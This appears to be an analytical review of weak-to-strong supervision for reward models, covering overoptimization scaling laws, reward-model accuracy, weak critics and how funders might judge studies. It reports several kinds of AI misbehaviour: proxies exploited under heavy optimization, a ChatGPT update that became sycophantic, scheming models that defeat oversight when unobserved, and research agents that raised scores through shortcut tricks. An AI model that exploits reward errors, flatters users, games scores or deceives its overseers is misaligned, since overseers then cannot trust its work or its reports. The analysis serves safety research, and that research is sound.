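They optimized the language model by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

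best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

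Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence and exploited the proxy to about the same extent. This is mildly encouraging for training a strong assistant with a weaker reward model, but a fivefold difference in size is far smaller than the gaps in the 2023 experiment.

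Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, which train the assistant directly on preferences. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

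σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If the data are the limit, raising 2pM from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only about 41%. The rule fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation. The theory covers random labeling errors but not the systematic ones a weak supervisor makes, which would presumably reduce the gain further. Collecting more weak labels therefore looks like a slow way to get a better assistant.

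### Reward model accuracy and the trained assistant

Low recovery matters more when a reward model's accuracy strongly affects the finished assistant. The strength of that effect differs between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests that included math, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's score on the paper's own benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

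Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The assistant averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that a comparable assistant reached with DPO. Very poor reward models did worse, and so did some of the highest-scoring ones when they came from a different base model than the assistant or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

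One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model gives two replies 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second provides much less to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

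(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the assistant's own responses to a prompt. If the assistant writes each of the two replies half the time, the variance is 0.16 under the first reward model and 0.0001 under the second. The minimum training time is then about 12 times as long with the second, other things being equal.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case that fits this theory. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of responses but gave nearly the same reward to every candidate in each group sampled during training. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the candidates better, and training with it produced the better assistant. The researchers inspected only eight groups per judge, so this is more an illustration than a general result.

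Some reward errors even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, a model trained on the true rewards settled on it for a long time. Wrongly scoring that response at −1 let the model move directly to the best one.

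Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They measured the reward models' accuracy in several ways, including some that ignored errors unlikely to do harm. None of these measures had a correlation above 0.4 with the improvement in the trained model, and some correlations were negative. They had to use another reward model as the "true" reward, although a GPT judge gave similar results.

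Weak correlations can also come from comparing reward models that are too similar. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after RLHF, but on one of its benchmarks all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate. Accuracy could predict little within that three-point range even if it matters a lot over a wider one. On that benchmark, a score that also considered the reward models' stated reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with results after RLHF. The choice of test pairs may matter too, since *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track the trained model's quality much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

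These findings make both low and high recovery harder to interpret. With a gap of at most about 12 points, as in the 2023 reward modeling experiment, raising recovery from 10% to 50% would add less than 5 points of accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, much larger differences in benchmark score had little effect on the assistant, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Better recovery would probably help more with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. All of this evidence comes from tasks where a person or a trusted model could score the finished assistant. A few points might matter much more on tasks where nobody would notice the assistant exploiting an error in the reward model.

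### Where the training signal comes from

Companies now combine several kinds of reward, and an OpenAI incident shows how much the combination matters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

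The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explains that the changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it also used such ratings to teach its models to apply written principles, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users could tell whether they liked a reply but not whether it was good for them, so in a sense they were weak supervisors. Human approval still influenced training enough in 2025 to make a major product worse.

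Training also uses human judgment outside reinforcement learning. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison quotes OpenAI's description of its process, which begins with finetuning on ideal responses written by people.

Anthropic gives its models a written constitution, but that doesn't show how much of the reward comes from AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model judges responses against written principles, but Burns and colleagues point out that the method still began with a phase of RLHF. Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers used the company's production preference data in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that human comparisons still had a role there.

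The main kinds of reward can fail in different ways:

| Kind of reward | What produces the score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | A model trained on people's choices | People prefer the worse response |
| Written principles | An AI judge that compares responses with the principles | The judge misapplies them, or they leave something out |
| Rubrics | An AI judge that checks a list of criteria | The list is incomplete, or the judge scores everything alike |
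| Checkable answers | A program that compares final answers or runs tests | Bad reasoning reaches the right answer, or the tests miss a bug |

It is unclear how much each kind of reward contributes at the leading companies in 2026. Rewards based on checkable answers depend least on human judgment, but they are also imperfect. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for math usually don't cover the intermediate steps and that tests for code are always incomplete.

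### Weak rewards in reinforcement learning

Even for math problems, the available answers may be few, wrong or missing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests each case with small Qwen and Llama models on math, science and graph problems.

With eight training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in math gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward leveled off at step 302. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10.8 points before its reward leveled off at step 55. On math and science, the Qwen models did about as well with eight problems as with 2,048, but Llama needed at least 512 to learn much that carried over to new problems.

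The researchers simulated a faulty answer key by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Results barely changed in most cases when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. On math and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models on those subjects and Qwen models on graph problems began to perform worse at 50%. This is a fairly demanding test because a model should easily learn errors it already tends to make.

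Rewards the models generated themselves worked much worse. Rewarding a model for being certain of its answers eventually ruined performance in every setting. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only the math-specialized Qwen models. Another Qwen model improved at science at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

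Rahman and colleagues trace Llama's failures to its reasoning, which often didn't support the correct answers it reached on math problems. After they pretrained a Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and finetuned it on worked reasoning, it improved under all three kinds of weak reward. Finetuning on final solutions alone mostly failed. As in the preference experiments, much depended on what the student could do before weak supervision began.

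The setup was easier than real weak supervision would be. The study used only problems that a model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, and only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Both choices require an answer key. The study also cites earlier work in which random rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones, so the gains with 70% wrong answers may partly reflect abilities that almost any training would bring out. Because the study used no weak model as a supervisor and no preference data, its results can't be converted into a recovery figure to compare with 10%.

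### Weak models as critics

A weak supervisor may be able to point out a problem in an answer without knowing the right answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer and the strong model revise it. The table shows the percentage correct with one attempt:

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Without critique | With critique |
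|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition math) | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. The IFEval gain is much larger, but some of it may come from having a second try, since the experiment did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique. In one test, the researchers chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts, the strong model still produced at least one correct response to 88.0% of IFEval prompts, compared with 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. But on GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain, so the critic's quality mattered there.

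Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as if they had received a good critique. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the model, without the critique, to match the word predictions it made when it had the critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of the last round.

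Choosing the best point and filtering the critiques both require correct answers, so the training method is unproven for tasks that nobody can check. People could still use the critique-and-revise step on such tasks, but they would have trouble telling a helpful critique from a misleading one.

### Where low recovery is still a warning

The 10% recovery is a concern for any plan to collect preferences from people who can't reliably judge the responses, train a reward model on those preferences in the ordinary way, and optimize a more capable assistant against it. People are likely to have trouble judging research proposals and the safety of complex code, for example. The reward model would keep most of its supervisors' errors, and heavy optimization would favor responses that exploit them. Low recovery is also a concern for best-of-n selection on such tasks, because accuracy matters more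 there.

It is much less of a concern for everyday chat, where people can usually tell good replies from bad ones, or for math and code that can be checked reliably. AI judges that apply principles or rubrics fall in between. They may also fail to recognize good work by a more capable assistant. The 10% figure can't be used to predict how badly, because it comes from students finetuned on a small model's labels.

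## What the spread between tasks implies for funding

Low recovery on reward modeling could be a reason to spend more on weak-to-strong research, because the task that matters most is the least solved, or to spend less, because the method failed where people most need it. The 2026 results support a third option, funding better tests before more methods. The right choice depends on how much the experiments show about whether weak supervision can work on preferences at all, and they show less than the headline numbers suggest.

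### Spending more because reward modeling matters most

The 2023 researchers shared this view. In a talk on December 9, 2023, a few days before the paper came out, Burns and colleagues called reward modeling "arguably what we care about even more" and said the area had plenty of easy progress left to make. Leike (2024), a coauthor who had since moved to Anthropic, said in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that he didn't much care about the language tasks, described the reward modeling curves as mostly flat, and concluded that more work was needed.

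People can already label tweets and science questions, so better recovery on those tasks would be worth far less than better recovery on judgments that people can't make. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) estimated that only 2 to 20 full-time researchers worked on weak-to-strong generalization, so a few grants could noticeably enlarge the field.

Recovery might not need to be close to 100% either. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post accompanying the 2023 paper, Leike's goal is an AI system that does alignment research better than people. He guesses that such a system would need up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of those factors. Another one or two could come from people's ability to judge work they couldn't have produced, which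 leaves one or two for other techniques. Leike calls the total a rough guess with sizable error bars, but it shows how even a modest contribution from weak supervision could be useful.

An important problem isn't necessarily one where another grant would help, which weakens this argument. A grant would help only if more work would raise recovery, and the claim about low-hanging fruit was made before anyone outside OpenAI had tried. Later methods have mostly brought modest gains on preference data, apart from the recovery of 0.97 that AI agents reached with the help of test scores.

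The ChatGPT comparisons are also only a stand-in for the task that matters, since people could read and mostly understand the replies being compared. The argument therefore supports research on judgments that people find hard, such as whether a long program is safe, more strongly than research on another method for chat preferences.

### Spending less because the method fails there

No researcher or funder seems to have argued publicly for cutting weak-to-strong funding because of the reward modeling result. The nearest argument is about deception. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh proposes testing every oversight method under two assumptions. If researchers assume the strong model isn't scheming (secretly working against its overseers), they can withhold the true labels and see which method does best. If they assume it is scheming, one team builds models that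 try to defeat the method, and another team has to get good results from those models anyway.

According to a note published with the post, no weak-to-strong technique will do well in the second test, but some scalable oversight techniques will. On this view, scalable oversight is the more reliable response to models that subvert their supervision when they think nobody can check.

Leike's post raises the related worry that using weak-to-strong training on a task nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking it. A skeptic could combine these points to argue that the money should go to methods that help people check. Recovery is low even on chat replies, which people can judge. On harder tasks nobody could measure recovery, and a deceptive model could behave well wherever people could measure it. On this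 view, even much better experimental results would leave the main doubt in place.

This is a serious argument, but it has little to do with the spread between tasks. A scheming model could defeat a method with 100% recovery as easily as one with 10%. Ansh also warns that the adversarial test is probably too harsh on weak-to-strong methods that read a model's internal states. These methods would fail if the opposing team could reshape those states, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do.

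Leike argues that bringing out a model's full ability would itself help against deception. If bad behavior is easier to spot than to produce, a monitor using its full ability should catch a model of similar size. But a subtle security flaw in a large program may be no easier to spot than to write.

The alternative has also had uneven results. In his talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to point out bugs that people had inserted into code. It missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT. But when people used it to judge whether solutions were correct, their accuracy rose too little to rule out chance.

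Another OpenAI experiment trained one model to convince a small verifier with correct solutions to grade-school math problems, and another to convince it with wrong ones. After more rounds of training, people given 45 seconds per solution were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. So scalable oversight also worked well on an easy task and less clearly on a harder one.

Ansh and Leike both see weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight as complements. Ansh thinks researchers should treat them as a single research direction and compare each method with the best of the other kind. In one hybrid, people can ask a model to criticize two replies before they choose between them and state their confidence. A reward model then trains only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. Leike suggests using weak-to-strong training as a check, so that nobody has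 to trust it on faith. Developers would train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a reward model trained on human labels using the best weak-to-strong method.

When Ansh wrote, few experiments could combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong research. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can follow instructions, while weak-to-strong research is most interesting when the gap between the models is large. The GPT-2-level supervisors of 2023 were far too weak to use a critique. That obstacle had shrunk by 2026, when Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student to write critiques for a half-billion-parameter supervisor, although this recovered at most 0.23 of the performance gap on chat preferences.

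*Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that weak-to-strong generalization could be seen as a model of the oversight problem, used to develop methods, rather than as a method itself. If so, poor recovery on preferences is a reason to keep using the experiment, because a test bed where existing methods already work is of little use for developing better ones.

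### Paying for tests before methods

Wen and colleagues argue for tests in their April 2026 report on the agents that reached 0.97. If agents can cheaply improve any well-defined score, the remaining shortage is of scores worth improving. They also point out that time researchers spend on well-specified problems is unavailable for vaguer ones that need human judgment.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study that gives better evidence on cost. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours on each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. They invented training methods, tried them on small open models and received scores from several benchmarks. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

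For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

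Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. That ratio of nearly 38 to 1 overstates the savings, because the $4 covers only the fees for running the agent's language model. The April figure of $22 an hour also included computing, which makes the ratio about 7 to 1. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who built the testing environment. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

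Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that paying experienced people to think of methods for an existing benchmark may be poor value. It is unclear how general this finding is, because giving each agent a different vague direction had helped in April.

Building the benchmarks still took careful human work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They also found that optimizing a single benchmark didn't produce a general improvement, so the agents had to do well on three to five at once.

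The agents' methods were supposed to preserve general ability, but scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Every method still passed because the test had only 200 prompts, which left each drop within the margin of error. A larger test set might have caught the loss.

The April agents had found a different kind of flaw. On the math task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the code task, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Both tricks raise the score without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

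A skeptic can reply that tests are hard to build for the same reason that weak supervision is necessary. If nobody can tell which of two research proposals is better, the correct answer can't be labeled. Leike's talk offers a partial solution, which is to deliberately add a flaw to a response of unknown quality. The altered version is probably worse, so the two form a labeled pair without anyone having to judge the original. The difficulty is making the flaws resemble those a model would produce.

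Ansh suggests looking for subjects that are as hard as alignment research but easier to check, possibly including the design of secure cryptography. Researchers could train a model on such a subject with reliable labels and hope that it also does well on alignment research. Ansh's intuition is that this would be easier than getting a model to generalize from easy tasks to hard ones.

Cheap searches on small models may also produce methods that fail on large ones, as happened in the April trial on production data. The August study was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which raised Opus's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet was optimizing that same score, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the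 gains last after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

This position has the best support of the three. Recovery on chat preferences is already well defined, and agents have raised it to 0.97, but it is still unclear whether weak supervision would work where people need it. Another method with a high score on the same test would add little. Work on methods still deserves some funding, though, because a test is hard to assess until researchers have tried good methods on it.

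### When a study is worth paying for

A study is useful to a funder if its result could change a decision. Here is an invented example. Option A is a large research program on weak supervision for preferences. It pays 10 if weak supervision can work on preference tasks and 1 if it can't. Option B, a safer project, pays 4 either way. The funder can afford only one of them and puts the probability that weak supervision can work at 0.3. Option A is then worth

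0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

on average, so the funder should choose B.

Now suppose the funder can first commission a study. If weak supervision can work, the study comes out positive with probability 0.8. If it can't, the study still comes out positive with probability 0.3. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. After a positive result, the probability that weak supervision can work is 0.24 / 0.45, or about 0.53, which makes A worth 5.8. The funder switches to A. After a negative result, A is worth only about 2, and the funder stays with B. The average payoff with the study is

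0.45 × 5.8 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.81

so the study is worth 0.81. If B is a $2 million grant, each unit of payoff costs $500,000, and the study is worth roughly $400,000.

A badly confounded study might come out positive with probability 0.8 if weak supervision can work and 0.7 if it can't. A positive result raises the probability that weak supervision can work only from 0.30 to 0.33, which makes A worth 3.96. The funder chooses B whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

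The value also depends on what the funder believed beforehand:

| Initial probability that weak supervision can work | Chance of a positive result if it can | Chance of a positive result if it can't | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

To choose A, a funder who starts at 0.1 would need stronger evidence than this study can give. A funder who starts at 0.5 would already choose A, but a negative result would change their mind, so the study is still useful to them. The last row shows a perfect study, whose value is the most that any study could be worth to a funder who starts at 0.3.

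### Which results should change a funder's mind

The funder should ask how likely each reported result would have been if weak supervision couldn't work on preferences, and how likely if it could. Most of the results would have been fairly likely either way.

The 10% recovery reported for reward modeling in 2023 came from naive finetuning. Naive finetuning also did poorly on classification when the gap between the weak and strong models was widest, but adding a confidence loss raised recovery there to nearly 80%. So naive finetuning can do poorly on a task where weak supervision can work. The 10% result should make funders doubt plans that rely on naive finetuning, but it is only slight evidence about whether better methods exist. The ranking of the three tasks is even weaker evidence because it is confounded.

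The 0.97, by contrast, may overstate how well the method generalizes, because agents that can see their test scores will probably end up with a high one even if their method wouldn't work elsewhere. The failed production trial isn't decisive either, since it used a different method. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the supervisors were so close to the strong ceiling that naive students could hardly have ended up far from it.

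Anthropic's 2025 assistant trained without human labels should count for somewhat more. It scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, which suggests that strong models have some usable idea of what people prefer. But the experiment had no weak supervisor, and another reward model scored the assistants.

Weak studies can together provide stronger evidence if their flaws are unrelated. Two independent positive results at 0.8 and 0.7 would raise the probability in the example from 0.30 to about 0.36, enough to make A the better choice. But the experiments here share several flaws. Most use chat replies that people can judge, and few test the reward model after optimization. A study that varied the labels, the labelers and the student's pretraining one at a time would come closer to 0.8 and 0.3.

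### What funders have done

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on December 14, 2023, with applications due February 18, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post by one of the program's organizers. In the talk five days earlier, Burns and colleagues had promised $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for work building on their paper. OpenAI later moved the prize money into the grants.

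OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announces a total of $10 million in grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

OpenAI's announcement listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its research directions, with the question "Can we understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision". OpenAI warned that methods relying on human supervision "may no longer be sufficient" for superhuman models. It didn't mention that recovery had differed between classification, chess and reward modeling, or ask specifically for work on reward modeling.

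In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, opened a larger call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside about $40 million over five months, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applications closed on April 15. The request's summary listed 21 research areas, which did not include weak-to-strong generalization or reward modeling.

Some of those areas come close. One covers models that trick human raters into giving them high scores, and another covers theory on why models generalize well or badly. The call gave priority to "control evaluations", which resemble Ansh's test with scheming models, especially for scalable oversight methods such as debate. Proposals for entirely new ways to align superintelligence had to meet a high standard.

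Open Philanthropy said that it favored areas its evaluators knew well and that this list didn't show which directions were objectively most important, so the list is not a verdict on weak-to-strong research. The summary cites no recovery results by task.

The field has also received smaller amounts of other money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, one grant supports a project at UC Berkeley that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go systems. These games are a sensible place to study models that really are better than people, although they have definite outcomes, unlike preferences.

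More recent calls for proposals have been broader or on other subjects. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, sought research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another, with proposals due by May 17, 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) offered up to $1 million for work on systems with many agents, with applications due by August 8, 2026.

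Coefficient Giving may issue another technical call. MATS's research fellowship description, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, lists writing a section of a future call as a possible task for fellows.

### What a grant on this question should require

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call, shows how specific a funder can be. For a control evaluation, applicants had to describe realistic tasks that offer a chance to do harm, a team that designs the safeguards and a strong opposing team that tries to defeat them. The guide kept these conditions separate from features that were merely welcome. A grant on weak supervision for preferences could set conditions of the same kind:

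- **Preference data from several sources.** The proposal should use at least three datasets with different labelers, and at least one should contain work that ordinary labelers find hard to judge but experts can assess. The ordinary labels then act as weak supervision from real people, whose mistakes may differ from a small model's. One dataset should stay unused until the method is final.
- **Accuracies beside recovery.** Researchers should report the accuracy of the supervisor, the student before and after training, and the ceiling, with the variation between runs. They should also choose models far enough apart. Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 15% of pairs. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, measuring recovery to within about 10 percentage points takes around 6,000 test pairs. If the gap is 2 points, it takes nearly 150,000.
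- **A comparison with scalable oversight.** The same supervisor should also label the data with the help of critiques from the strong model. Otherwise the funder can't tell whether better training or better labels would be the cheaper way to improve.
- **A test after optimization.** Researchers should train one assistant against the supervisor's reward model, one against the student's and one against the ceiling's, then have people compare the replies at several stages of training. Picking the best of many replies with each reward model is a cheaper first check, since it requires no reinforcement learning.
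- **A trial at scale.** The method should work on a model much larger than the one used to develop it, with preference data of the kind companies actually use. Burns and colleagues proposed a practical milestone, which was to train GPT-4 to follow instructions using only supervision at the level of GPT-3. A current version would use a recent large model and a much weaker supervisor.

If agents search for the methods, the grant should also separate the scores they can see from the final test. The August study is a good model. The agents optimized for one set of benchmarks, the researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and the final test was an automated audit that was not used in either step.

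Few academic groups could meet all these conditions, mainly because the trial at scale needs a company's models and data. A funder could pay in stages. The April search cost about $18,000, so even OpenAI's smallest grant, $100,000, would pay for five searches of that size, though not for the people to run them. The funder could hold the larger payment, for optimization and the trial at scale, until a method has worked on the unused dataset and a company has agreed to take part.
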